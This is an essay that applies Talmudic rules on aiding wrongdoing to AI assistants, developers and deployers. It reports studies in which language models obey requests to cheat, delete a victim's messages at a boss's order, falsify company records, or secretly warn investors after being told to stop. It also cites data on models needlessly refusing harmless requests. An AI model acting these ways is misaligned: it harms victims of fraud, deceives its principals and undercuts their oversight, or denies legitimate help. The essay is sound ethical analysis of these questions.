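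An assistant that writes the false invoice and leaves the consultant to press "send" falls between these cases. If the wrong is deceiving the client, the writing comes before it, and the *Ketav Sofer*'s leniency seems to apply. That is hard to accept. Weinberg's restriction helps here, because a consultant who has said that he didn't work the hours has made his plan clear. Under that version of the rule, an assistant could explain things that have an innocent use, but would have to stop once the user had made the fraud plain, even if the fraud was still a day away.

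The rabbis treat information as a form of help, as in the case of a Jewish driver who asks a pedestrian for directions on the Sabbath. A lecture from Yeshivat Har Etzion says that the pedestrian may, strictly speaking, answer. The man will drive with or without directions, and good ones will shorten the trip. The pedestrian also helps him only to find a place, not to drive. The lecture adds that the help comes before the violation, which is odd because the driver is already on the road. It still says it is better to answer "I don't know", a small untruth that it permits for the sake of good relations. That may be tactful, but a developer shouldn't copy it, because users who knew that an assistant sometimes feigned ignorance couldn't tell when it really didn't know.

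### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when people hand dishonest work to machines.

Most of the experiments used a die. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and reported them one by one, earning as many cents for each roll as the number reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

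| How the participant gave the report | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The figures were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even one notch towards profit. Still, people clearly cheated more when they could get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

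This is a serious difficulty for the Ritva's test, which catches people who state a wrongful purpose. These participants cheated most when they could give a respectable instruction like "maximize profit" instead. A developer could partly fix this by having an assistant ask what the user means when the profitable course is dishonest. The user would then have to ask for dishonesty explicitly or give it up. The experiments didn't test such a question, but people who had to write out each rule were more honest, which suggests that the question would deter some people from cheating.

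In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and for a language model. In the die task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But GPT-4 obeyed 93% of open requests to cheat, while human agents obeyed 42%, although the humans stood to earn a bonus by complying. One of these requests, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, included the words "please cheat for the maximum". In a further test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

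The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. But humans and GPT-4 declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases. The other 39% of the humans declared part of it, so many of the people who didn't obey still cheated to some extent.

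Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the newer models in the die task. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. No developer could write such a ban in advance for every kind of fraud.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on 2026 models. The closest studies use more dramatic stories and can't show whether the rates have changed.

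In *I must delete the evidence* (January 2026), Rivasseau tested 16 models, each acting as the monitor of staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement and then writes to a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models deleted them in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time.

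Claude 3.5 Sonnet was another of the four, though it had obeyed nearly every request to cheat at dice. Its obedience evidently depended on the stakes, so a rate measured with only cents at stake is weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone is bleeding. It may be better evidence of how a model will respond when asked to pad an invoice.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the consultant's. A founder closing his start-up has paid himself $35,000, and he asks an AI agent on his laptop to tidy the company's files. Each of 13 models ran the scenario 20 times. DeepSeek V4 falsified the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, were looking for scenarios in which models fail, and they caution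 against ranking models by the results.

In the run described most fully, the founder never admitted to fraud. He called the line about the payment "outdated/confusing", and GPT-5.5 removed it, though it had already read the lawyer's note telling him not to send investors any figures before she approved them. A rule that applied only after a confession would have allowed this edit, so an assistant with access to someone's files has to consider what it has read there as well as what the user tells it. Later the founder asked for false board minutes, and GPT-5.5 refused.

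In another run, GPT-5.5 went to the opposite extreme. After the founder had told it to stop, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer and warned the investors. The ban on assisting requires a helper only to withhold his help, though the Tosafists' phrase about "separating" a person from sin might seem to support going further. A duty to rebuke would mean speaking to the founder, not going behind his back. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should likewise refuse and must not act as an enforcer of law or morality. Lynch and colleagues agree that refusing is safer, since the model may be wrong about the user's guilt.

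The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a broader test, Philosophy Bench, which gives models 100 ethical dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Language models, including Opus 4.7, judged the responses. These results suggest that obedience now varies a great deal between companies' models.

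### No agent for wrongdoing

When an AI agent sends the false invoice, the user might say that the agent did it. A rule in Jewish law seems to support him.

Ordinarily, an agent's act counts as the act of the person who sent him, so a man can betroth a woman or sell a field through someone else. The Talmud makes an exception for wrongdoing (Kiddushin 42b). If Reuven sends Shimon to burn down a neighbour's barn, Shimon is liable and Reuven is not. The Talmud's reason is that when a master and his pupil give conflicting orders, one should obey the master. Here God is the master and Reuven the pupil. Shimon heard both commands and followed the wrong one, so the fire is his own doing. Reuven must still answer to heaven, even though no court can punish him.

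The reason assumes an agent who is subject to the higher command, and another passage (Bava Metzia 10b) considers one who isn't. A person's courtyard can acquire things for him, much as an agent would, and a thief can use it to take possession of a stolen animal. Ravina and Rav Sama explain why the exception for wrongdoing doesn't protect him. Ravina says it applies only when the agent is bound by the commandment himself, and Rav Sama says it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act. A courtyard meets neither condition, so the thief is liable.

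Software fails Ravina's condition too, since the commandments bind people, so on his view a user can't shift the blame to the assistant. It is less clear whether software can choose, as Rav Sama's condition requires. In Rivasseau's test, Grok 4 deleted messages in five runs out of ten and declined in the other five, which from the outside looks something like choosing. But varying output doesn't prove choice, since dice also give different results on different throws. If models did choose, Rav Sama's reasoning could free the user from liability and leave it with a program that can neither pay nor repent, which is a good practical reason to prefer Ravina's answer here.

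Joshua Falk, a Polish commentator who died in 1614, gave a more practical reason for excusing the sender. The sender can say he never expected the agent to obey him over God. Someone who asked a stranger to cheat in the die experiment could have said this with some plausibility, since most of the strangers didn't fully comply, but someone who asked GPT-4 could not.

An older precedent favours the user. The Mishnah rules that a man who sends a small child out with fire is exempt in a human court, though guilty before heaven. The child, like an AI assistant, isn't bound by the commandments. Because a child can't serve as a legal agent, the court asks only whether the man did the damage himself. Resh Lakish held that he did if he gave the child a burning flame, but not if he gave him a coal that the child had to fan. Rabbi Yohanan was more lenient, even about the flame. By analogy, dictating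 the false figures to an AI is like giving the child a flame. A user who turns the dial to "maximize profit" is closer to the man who gave the child a coal, so he may be exempt in court though still guilty before heaven.

None of this excuses the developer, who sent nobody and whose fault, if any, is having helped. But the Talmud's reasoning does describe what he has to build, which is a model that obeys the master over the pupil. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the user's instructions, which is meant to have this effect, but in the die experiments models usually obeyed the user. Human agents have consciences of their own, and more than half of them held back from full cheating at some cost to themselves. A developer who sells an agent that obeys such requests removes that person, and under the *Ketav Sofer*'s rule it is no defence that the user could have filled in the false report himself.

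## Requests that may or may not lead to harm

A nazirite who asks for wine plainly means to drink it. Most requests are less clear. Someone who buys a crowbar may want to open a crate or break into a neighbour's house, and the shopkeeper usually can't tell which.

The rabbis dealt with this uncertainty mainly in laws about the sabbatical year. Every seventh year, Jewish farmland in Israel must lie fallow. Whatever grows by itself belongs to nobody, and people may gather it to eat. Some farmers ignored these rules, so anyone who sold them tools had to consider what the tools were for.

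### Ploughs, sickles and a ploughing cow

A mishnah (Shevi'it 5:6), translated in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.5.3*, lists things that a craftsman may not sell in the sabbatical year, including a plough, a yoke and a winnowing fork. He may sell a sickle or a cart. The principle is that people may sell a tool unless all its uses are forbidden.

Rabbi Jonah explains in the Palestinian Talmud that the ban covers sales to customers suspected of breaking the sabbatical laws. If the seller knows nothing about a customer, he may sell him any tool with a permitted use.

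The size of an order can also be evidence of what the buyer intends. A potter may sell a customer five jars for oil and fifteen for wine, because people usually bring home about that much ownerless produce. The mishnah allows for someone who has gathered more, but a customer who wants two hundred jars is probably farming.

In the Mishnah, the schools of Shammai and Hillel disagree about selling a ploughing cow to a farmer suspected of doing forbidden work. The school of Shammai forbids it, but the school of Hillel, which later law follows, allows it because he might slaughter the cow. The Palestinian Talmud remarks that people don't usually slaughter ploughing cattle, and a note to the translation adds that a trained ox normally costs much more than one sold for meat. So the innocent use has to be possible, but it needn't be likely. The same mishnah lets people change coins for this farmer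 even if they know he has workers to pay, unless he says the money is for forbidden work.

In a passage about livestock and the Sabbath (Avodah Zarah 15b), Rav Huna sold a cow to a non-Jew, relying on a ruling by the school of Hillel. Other rabbis argued over whether his case was like the one Hillel's school had ruled on, and Rav Ashi settled the matter with a general rule. In the translation in Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 15*, one assigns an innocent motive whenever possible, but not otherwise.

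AI assistants receive many requests like these. Someone who asks which painkillers are dangerous in large doses may be a parent clearing out a medicine cabinet, or may be thinking of suicide. Rav Ashi's rule would let the assistant answer unless something else in the conversation suggested suicide. A program that locks a hospital's files and displays a ransom demand is more like the plough, since hardly anyone has a good use for it. An assistant could also apply something like the potter's limit, since a teacher might want three fake product reviews for a lesson on spotting them, but probably not 4,000 in different voices.

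### A sieve for counting coins

Another mishnah, which appears in both Shevi'it and Gittin (5:9), allows a woman to lend a sieve, a hand mill or an oven to a neighbour she suspects of misusing sabbatical produce. The reason given is *darkhei shalom*, good relations between people.

The Palestinian Talmud, in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.5.4*, lists other uses the neighbour could have for these things. She might count coins in the coarse sieve, sift sand through the fine one, grind spices in the mill or keep bundles of flax in the oven. Medieval authorities disagreed about how much these weak excuses had to justify.

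Bankier's *For the Sake of Peace or Benefit of the Doubt?* explains the puzzle behind the disagreement. If people may sell any tool that has a permitted use, it isn't clear why lending a sieve should also need to be justified by good relations.

Rabbenu Tam, the leading Tosafist of the twelfth century, answered that this neighbour has nothing in her house except forbidden produce. Her request for a sieve is therefore almost as incriminating as a request for a plough, and only the need to keep the peace lets the lender rely on the remote chance that she wants it for coins. Refusing to sell harms relations less than refusing to lend, because a disappointed buyer can suppose that the seller wanted a better price.

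Nahmanides and others thought that the neighbour might well have permitted food to sift. In their view, people should ideally avoid handing over anything that someone might misuse. Sellers are exempt because they live by selling, but a lender gains nothing and needs another reason. Meiri pointed instead to ownership. A borrowed sieve, unlike a sold one, still belongs to the lender, so the neighbour may do the forbidden work with her property.

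Nahmanides' explanation supports leniency for AI companies, since they also make their living by selling. But it fits a village potter, who might go hungry if he turned away every doubtful customer, better than a company that can easily afford to lose a few. Meiri's explanation supports caution. People who use an assistant over the internet never possess the model, and the company's own machines produce every answer, so the company is more like the woman who lends her sieve than a shopkeeper.

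### Eggs, wedding halls and degrees of doubt

The Chatam Sofer later applied these rules to selling eggs to non-Jews. To explain why Jews could do this, he reasoned that the buyer might hatch a whole egg instead of eating it. He admitted that this was unlikely and cited Rabbenu Tam on remote uses.

Moshe Feinstein derived a broader leniency from the rule about ploughs. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, he held that *mesayea*, the rabbinic ban on assisting, covers only things the other person will use solely for wrongdoing. The owner of a wedding hall may therefore rent it to people who will probably break Jewish law at the party, because a hall normally serves permitted purposes. A stricter commentary that Bankier cites allows the sale of a tool with two uses only when both are about equally likely, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about the cow.

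Authorities also disagree about whether the biblical ban applies when the wrong is uncertain. Yeshivat Har Etzion reports that some are lenient in every such case, reasoning that a person hasn't enabled a sin if it might never happen. This is unusual, because halakha normally requires caution when a biblical law may be at stake. Other authorities are lenient only when the helper supplies a means and not the forbidden thing itself. They would allow selling a cow to someone who may plough with it, but presumably not giving a cup of wine to someone who may be a nazirite.

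An assistant that explains what a doctor's note usually contains supplies information that could help someone forge one, but that an honest clinic clerk might also want. If it produces a finished note with a doctor's name and signature, it has supplied the forbidden thing itself.

### Weapons

The rabbis were much less willing to assume an innocent purpose when the object was a weapon. An early ruling in the same discussion (Avodah Zarah 15b) forbids Jews to sell weapons to non-Jews, to sharpen weapons for them, or to sell them neck chains and shackles. Rav Dimi bar Abba extended the ban to Jewish bandits. Banning sales to a bandit who kills would be too obvious to need stating, so the Talmud interprets his ruling as referring to one who only steals, since he might still use the weapon to escape if caught.

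The seller therefore has to consider a killing that the buyer isn't planning. Nobody in the discussion suggests an innocent use for a bandit's sword, such as guarding his own house.

The rabbis set limits even here. Sefaria's *Avodah Zarah.16a.3* continues with a dispute about selling shields. One objection is that if Jews couldn't sell shields because they might protect an enemy, they couldn't sell wheat or barley either. One reply is that ideally they wouldn't, but refusing to sell food would cause too much hostility. The final ruling permits selling shields.

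Rav Adda bar Ahava forbade the sale of iron blocks because smiths could forge them into weapons. The Talmud points out that smiths could also melt down hoes and axes to make weapons, so it limits his ruling to Indian iron, a superior kind used only for weapons. A mishnah on the same page forbids selling bears, lions or anything else that can injure the public.

By Rav Ashi's time, Jews were selling weapons, and he explained that they sold them to the Persians, "who protect us". The Freehof Institute's *Halakhah and Firearms Part One* quotes Meiri's comment that people who depend on someone's protection should help him as much as they can. Maimonides also let Jews sell arms to soldiers of the country where they lived, according to My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 16*.

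Rav Ashi must have known that some Persian soldier would use his sword on an innocent person. He permitted the sales anyway, because the army as a whole kept the community safe. So he judged the buyers as a class and considered the benefit of supplying them.

The distinction between hoes and Indian iron carries over well to dangerous knowledge. Almost any chemistry lesson could contribute something to a weapon, but an assistant that refused to teach chemistry for that reason would be like a merchant who refused to sell hoes. Giving instructions for making a nerve agent stable enough to store is like selling Indian iron. The Persian precedent would support a developer who gave hacking tools to the security teams that protect hospitals but not to the public, provided the developer had verified the teams' identities.

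### Creating the temptation

In some of the Talmud's cases, nobody asks for help, and one person tempts another into a wrong he might never have considered. Rav objected to lending money without witnesses because the borrower might be tempted to deny the debt. Hadran's *Bava Metzia 75* summarizes Resh Lakish's different worry, that if the borrower did deny it, people would think the lender was lying and curse him. Both wanted lenders to have witnesses, which took little effort and removed most of the temptation, but neither said that people should stop lending.

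In a second case (Mo'ed Katan 17a), a maidservant in the household of Rabbi Judah the Prince, who compiled the Mishnah, saw a man hitting his grown son. She declared that the father should be excommunicated for placing a stumbling block before the blind. Posen Library's *Rabbi’s Maidservant on Striking an Adult Son* explains that the son might hit back, which is a capital offence in the Torah. The father broke the ban even though his son hadn't hit back.

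Rav Huna tore silk garments in front of his son to see whether he would lose his temper (Kiddushin 32a, Sefaria translation). The Talmud asks whether this broke *lifnei iver*, since an angry son might have insulted his father. It answers that Rav Huna had waived his right to honour beforehand, so his son wouldn't have broken the commandment to honour one's father by shouting at him.

AI assistants can also create temptation, since many end an answer by offering to do something more. Suppose a user asks for help with an expenses claim, and the assistant offers to "round up" the mileage. The user may never have thought of cheating. The assistant can't claim that it gave him the benefit of the doubt, because it came up with the idea. As with Rav's witnesses, the precaution has little downside, since a developer can train a model not to volunteer dishonest suggestions without making it less useful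 to honest people.

### When refusing does more harm

Moses Isserles ruled that nobody may give food to a person who will eat it without saying a blessing. Taken strictly, this would stop an observant Israeli from offering a secular plumber a glass of water, but two leading twentieth-century authorities explained why it shouldn't.

Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, argued that people who refuse to help in every doubtful case end up placing stumbling blocks themselves. They withhold kindness from neighbours who are merely ignorant of the law, and the resentment leads both sides to break the commandment against hatred. He considered this no less serious than the sin they were trying to prevent. He concluded that the sages had balanced these concerns by being strict where a sin was certain and lenient where it was in doubt. A book about him, which Yeshivat Har Etzion cites, says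 he also allowed serving food to a guest who clearly wouldn't say a blessing, because eating without one breaks only a rabbinic rule, while hating one's host breaks a biblical one.

Shlomo Zalman Auerbach permitted helping even when the lesser wrong was certain. He reasoned that if the plumber goes away thirsty and insulted, he may come to despise Judaism, which is far worse than drinking water without a blessing. Auerbach compared this to amputating a diseased leg to save the rest of the body. Similarly, he said that if a man is about to drink wine that the Torah forbids, and the only way to stop him is to offer wine that breaks a rabbinic rule, one should offer it.

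Aharon Lichtenstein pointed out that Auerbach's reasoning works only if helping is a separate offence. On the shared-wrong theory, which Lichtenstein found compelling, whoever serves the water has taken part in drinking without a blessing, and it shouldn't matter what serving it prevents later. Lichtenstein nevertheless accepted Auerbach's ruling in practice.

Feinstein was stricter about one common case, inviting people to a Sabbath event when they are likely to drive there. He allowed an invitation only if the guest could walk, and even then he forbade advertising the event with flyers. Auerbach allowed such invitations if the event had an educational purpose and the host offered guests somewhere to stay nearby, even if a guest declined the offer and drove.

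A similar problem arises when a nineteen-year-old tells an assistant that he is taking ecstasy at a party tonight and asks how to avoid overheating. If the assistant refuses, he will probably go to the party knowing less. Auerbach's reasoning supports telling him about water, rest and the signs that he needs an ambulance, because he will take the drug anyway and the answer may prevent a death. Someone who holds the shared-wrong theory would have to distinguish between helping him take the drug and helping him survive it. That distinction is fair, but it is harder to draw if he asks about doses.

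In both the Hazon Ish's case and Auerbach's, the person who eats without a blessing doesn't injure anyone else, so neither argument shows that a helper may risk one person's safety to avoid offending another. If a user might be planning to poison his wife, the risk of offending him matters very little.

### One request in 10,000

Suppose people ask an assistant how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. Nearly all of them own such a car and want to protect it, but one in 10,000 is a thief. Any single answer is very probably harmless, but after about 46,000 answers, the chance that at least one has gone to a thief passes 99%. After a million, the assistant has probably helped around 100 thieves and 999,900 other people.

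Not every thief will steal a car because of the answer. Some could have found the same information elsewhere, and some will lose their nerve. Suppose each of the 100 thieves does, on average, extra harm worth *H*, and each of the 999,900 other people gains a benefit worth *B*. The answers do more good than harm if 999,900 × *B* is greater than 100 × *H*, which means *H* must be less than 9,999 × *B*. If the answer is worth £1 to a car owner, it is worth giving as long as the average thief does less than about £10,000 of extra damage with it.

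The number of answers does not affect this comparison, because giving a thousand times as many answers would multiply both the benefit and the harm by a thousand. But with more answers, the developer can be more certain that some harm will happen.

The severity of the possible harm matters a great deal when weighing it against the benefits of answering. If users asked how to make a virus spread more easily, one successful misuse in a million answers could kill thousands of people, and no plausible benefit to the other users would make up for that. The benefit to other users matters too. A warning about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could save lives, and a would-be poisoner could read the same warning on the bottle.

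Putting a price on harm in this way is problematic because the car owners who benefit are mostly not the ones whose cars are stolen, and halakha doesn't let one person's convenience justify another's death. But the calculation helps show which facts a developer needs to know.

### Judging the answer or the policy

Most of the leniencies for uncertain cases depend on doubt about whether the sin will happen. The Hazon Ish relied on this doubt, as did the authorities who think the biblical ban doesn't cover uncertain wrongs. A neighbour who lends one sieve doesn't know whether it will be used for a sin, but a developer who decides how his model will answer a million people knows that some of them will misuse the answer, though not which ones. The rabbinic sources don't appear to address whether to judge each answer separately or all of them together.

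The best argument for judging each answer separately is the mishnah's ruling on the craftsman. Over forty years he might sell thousands of sickles and be practically certain that some customers had used them on a forbidden crop. Yet the mishnah permits each sale and has no rule about the total. Feinstein similarly held that a teacher needn't stop teaching Torah because a non-Jew may be listening, even though the Talmud restricts teaching non-Jews Torah.

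Feinstein's ban on flyers may support the opposite conclusion. Yeshivat Har Etzion doesn't give his reason, and he may have thought that publicity encourages people more than a private invitation does. Whatever his reason, his ruling allows a host to do something for one guest that he may not do for the public.

Taragin also asks whether a helper breaks *lifnei iver* immediately or only when the other person sins. The story of the father who hit his son suggests that the breach is immediate. Taragin finds support for the other view in a story about a sage who regretted a sale and chased the buyer, presumably to undo the sale before any sin occurred. In the Talmud's version, the sage, Rabba, had sold a donkey to a man suspected of reselling animals to non-Jews. Rabba ran three parasangs (roughly twelve kilometres) after the man but didn't catch him.

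If the breach depends on the result, the developer breaks the ban each time a thief steals a car that he couldn't have stolen without the answer, and the 999,900 harmless answers don't count against him. If the breach is immediate, it depends on whether the answer was a stumbling block when the model gave it. A risk of one in 10,000 seems too small to make it one, at least compared with the risk in hitting a grown man in the face. So the immediate-breach view, which sounds stricter, could turn out to be more lenient here.

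It is still better to judge the policy, because that is what the developer chooses. Like a deployer who writes one instruction for every user, he can know roughly what its overall effects will be. Judging the policy needn't make him refuse more often than the craftsman did. Read as a policy, the craftsman's permission lets people supply useful things to the public even though a few customers will misuse them, when the wrong is one like harvesting in the sabbatical year. The law about weapons shows that this reasoning doesn't extend to killing unless the buyers as a group make people safer.

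Judging the policy also gives a developer duties that the craftsman didn't have. Rabbi Yohanan said that someone who lends a measuring vessel, and later finds the borrower using it on a forbidden crop, doesn't have to say anything. That is reasonable for one vessel, but a developer who finds that thieves have started using a particular answer can change it for everyone who asks from then on. If he doesn't, he has chosen the same policy again, this time knowing that thieves use it.

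### How developers handle doubtful requests

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether a request was harmful, and then either to answer fully or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the method that replaced this for GPT-5. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within OpenAI's safety rules, and penalizes serious violations more heavily than minor ones. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a particular firework, and who might be planning a display or building a bomb. A full answer could help the person build a bomb, while a refusal would be no help with a display. A model trained on safe completions can instead explain the general principles, leave out the figures and suggest checking the manufacturer's instructions.

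This method resembles the mishnah about tools, because it depends mainly on what the model hands over and less on who might be asking. It also resembles Auerbach's condition that a host offer his guests a bed, since the user gets a safe way to do what he says he wants and may ignore it. But the method can also keep the figures from honest people who may need them, such as a licensed display engineer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer than an earlier model, o3, on requests with both good and bad uses, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. The company ran these tests itself, and the two models also differed in other ways.

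Since Claude usually can't check who is writing, Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Other requests are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is slight or the benefit to the remaining senders is large.

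That is a judgment about a policy, and both extremes have rabbinic parallels. The school of Hillel let people sell the cow although most buyers would probably plough with it, and Rav Dimi wouldn't let them sell a sword to a thief who had no plan to kill. Neither Claude nor Anthropic has accurate figures for how many of the people asking intend harm. If Claude overestimates that number, it will refuse people who have done nothing to deserve suspicion, and it won't receive any sign of the error.

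Researchers measure needless refusal by giving models harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, a set of such requests by Paul Röttger and colleagues, includes questions like how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, refused 38% of the safe questions outright when it ran with its original standing instructions. That model is long out of date, so the figure illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is now. The 2026 study *Blind Refusal* tested only requests to get around rules that arguably didn't deserve obedience, so it doesn't give a rate for ordinary conversations either.

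Even a low rate of needless refusal affects many people when malicious users are rare. If a careful model refuses 90 of the 100 thieves in the example of a million questions about keyless cars, but also refuses 1% of everyone else, it turns away 9,999 honest people, or about 111 for every thief it refuses. The Hazon Ish's objection to treating neighbours as suspects seems decisive for a question about cars. But if the question were about spreading a virus, it would be reasonable to turn away 111 researchers to stop one murderer, especially if the developer gave the researchers some way to prove who they were.

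## Harm that passes through several hands

A developer who sells access to a model may never deal with the person who misuses it. For example, the developer may sell access to a deployer who offers the model to the public, and a member of the public may use it to commit fraud. A similar chain appears in the Talmud's discussion of incense. Abaye, the fourth-century rabbi who applied the verse to non-Jews, holds that the person at the start of the chain has not broken *lifnei iver*.

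### A bundle of frankincense

A mishnah lists goods that Jews may not sell to idolaters, including pine cones, white figs, frankincense and white roosters. The Steinsaltz Center's *Avoda Zara 13a-b* (2018) gives *lifnei iver* as the reason.

An early ruling makes an exception for wholesale trade (Avodah Zarah 14a). A Jew may sell any of these goods in a bundle of at least three manehs, the weight of 300 dinars or roughly a kilogram. Sefaria's *Jewish Value* explains that someone who buys that much clearly intends to resell it, not to sacrifice it. A large order is therefore a reason to allow the sale, whereas the potter had to be wary of a customer who wanted two hundred jars.

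An objection in the Talmud is that the merchant may resell the frankincense to people who will burn it before idols. As translated in the Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Yod Daled, Part 1*, Abaye replies that the commandment applies to a person who trips the blind himself, but not to one who supplies somebody else who may trip them. Halakhists call the second case *lifnei delifnei*, "before the one before".

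Greene (2025), a rabbi who blogs about the Talmud, gives a practical reason for the rule. If Jews had to worry about every later buyer, they could never trade with pagans, which would ruin them. But commercial need didn't always prevail, since the rabbis forbade selling pagans large working animals such as oxen.

### Why the middleman matters

Abaye doesn't explain his rule. According to Taragin, the simplest explanation is that the seller hasn't created a hazard, because the person he deals with won't sin with the goods. A merchant who trades in frankincense isn't worshipping anything, and if anyone puts a stumbling block before a worshipper, it is the merchant.

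Solomon ben Adret, a thirteenth-century authority in Barcelona known as the Rashba, thought the rule depended on likelihood. In his view, Abaye was lenient only because the buyer was unlikely to pass the goods on to someone who would sin with them. He gives the example of meat that still contains the sciatic nerve, which Jews may not eat. In a town where Jews usually buy their meat from non-Jewish suppliers, a Jew may not sell such meat to one of those suppliers. The supplier is allowed to eat the nerve, but Jews will probably end up eating the meat.

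Both explanations permit the sale when misuse is unlikely. When misuse is likely and the middleman does nothing wrong himself, the simple explanation still permits the sale, but the Rashba forbids it.

The Rashba's view is hard to reconcile with the frankincense case. The merchant's customers include the people to whom a Jew may not sell a handful directly. If they are likely enough to burn it that a Jew must refuse them, they seem just as likely to burn it when they buy it from the merchant. The Rashba could answer that the ban on small sales was a precaution, and that the merchant might also supply doctors and perfumers. This is possible, though the Talmud doesn't mention doctors or perfumers.

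A worse problem with the simple explanation is that anyone can exploit it. A man who may not sell a sword to a murderer could sell it to an unsuspecting shopkeeper on the murderer's street, knowing the murderer would come in next and buy it. For serious harm, at least, the Rashba's rule makes more sense.

A difference in knowledge may reconcile the two cases, though neither Abaye nor the Rashba mentions it. The worshipper knows what he is burning, but the Jewish diner presumably can't see that the nerve is still in his meat. People who sin unknowingly may deserve protection even when the harm passes through more intermediaries than it would for people who choose to sin.

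Even under the simple explanation, a seller isn't excused if the buyer does wrong by passing the goods on. Abaye objected when Rabba sold a donkey to a Jew. The buyer would himself break the law by reselling it to a non-Jew, so he was the blind person in the verse.

### Selling access to a model

None of these authorities had AI in mind, so applying their rule to a developer means reasoning by analogy. Suppose a deployer uses a developer's model in an app that drafts appeals for donations. People use it to write 10,000 appeals a month, 20 of them for invented illnesses. The deployer doesn't know about the 20 and has taken reasonable care. Under either explanation, the developer has not violated lifnei iver.

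Now suppose that 6,000 of the appeals are frauds and the deployer still has no idea. Under the simple explanation, the developer has done nothing wrong, because his customer has done nothing wrong. The Rashba would forbid the developer to keep supplying the app once he knew how people mostly used it. Unlike the incense seller, who never saw the merchant's customers, the developer may well find out before the deployer does, since his own machines write every appeal.

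If the deployer finds out and carries on because the fraudsters pay well, he is in the position of the man who bought Rabba's donkey. A developer who knows this and keeps supplying him is helping the deployer himself to do wrong.

| What the deployer knows | How people mostly use the app | Simple explanation | Rashba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the frauds | Honestly | Developer may sell | Developer may sell |
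| Nothing about the frauds | For fraud | Developer may sell | Developer may not sell |
| That most users are frauds | For fraud | Developer may not sell | Developer may not sell |

The last row assumes that the deployer has a duty not to help fraudsters. The *Sedei Hemed* and the *Peri Megadim* disagree about whether *lifnei iver* gives a non-Jewish deployer such a duty. The *Peri Megadim* holds that it does, but this is hard to reconcile with Abaye's ruling. If a non-Jew may not help others commit idolatry, the incense merchant does wrong whenever he supplies a worshipper, and the Jew who supplied the merchant should be guilty, as Rabba was. To answer this, the *Peri Megadim* would need something like the Rashba's explanation, that the merchant might never supply a worshipper. Outside halakha, the assumption requires only the ordinary belief that it is wrong to help people steal.

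The analysis so far treats the deployer as a separate person in the chain, but some deployers do very little. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a responsum (a formal answer to a question of Jewish law) by the Conservative rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019), includes a precedent for them. A Jew can extend the distance he may walk on the Sabbath by having food placed at a certain spot beforehand. The Talmud lets him send the food by elephant or monkey, as long as a person receives it at the other end (Eruvin 31b). Later authorities called a purely mechanical step like this the "act of a monkey" and on that basis let people send a bill of divorce by courier, treating the courier as transport rather than as the husband's legal agent.

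A deployer whose app only passes messages between users and the model resembles the courier, so the developer is dealing with the users directly and cannot rely on *lifnei delifnei* for protection. A deployer who writes the standing instructions, chooses whom to serve and watches for abuse is more like the incense merchant, who runs his own business. The label should depend on what the deployer actually decides, even though developers might prefer to call every customer a merchant.

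### Who answers for a machine

The Conservative movement's law committee approved Nevins's responsum by 18 votes to none in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Nevins connects AI to *lifnei iver* in a single remark, where he observes that AI systems often prompt people to act against their own interests, by recommending unnecessary purchases or influencing their votes, and says that this "could match" what the rabbis meant by a stumbling block. He credits the idea to a colleague, Micah Peltz. The remark concerns bad advice, not help with wrongdoing, and none of his formal rulings depends on it.

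The responsum is mostly about machines that act for people, such as self-driving cars and weapons. Nevins starts from the rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing and from the case of the thief's courtyard. He concludes that a machine has neither duties nor free will, so liability stays with a person. That person may be the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor or the user, depending on who is most responsible for the particular action. He adds that the law must have some way to divide fault among several people.

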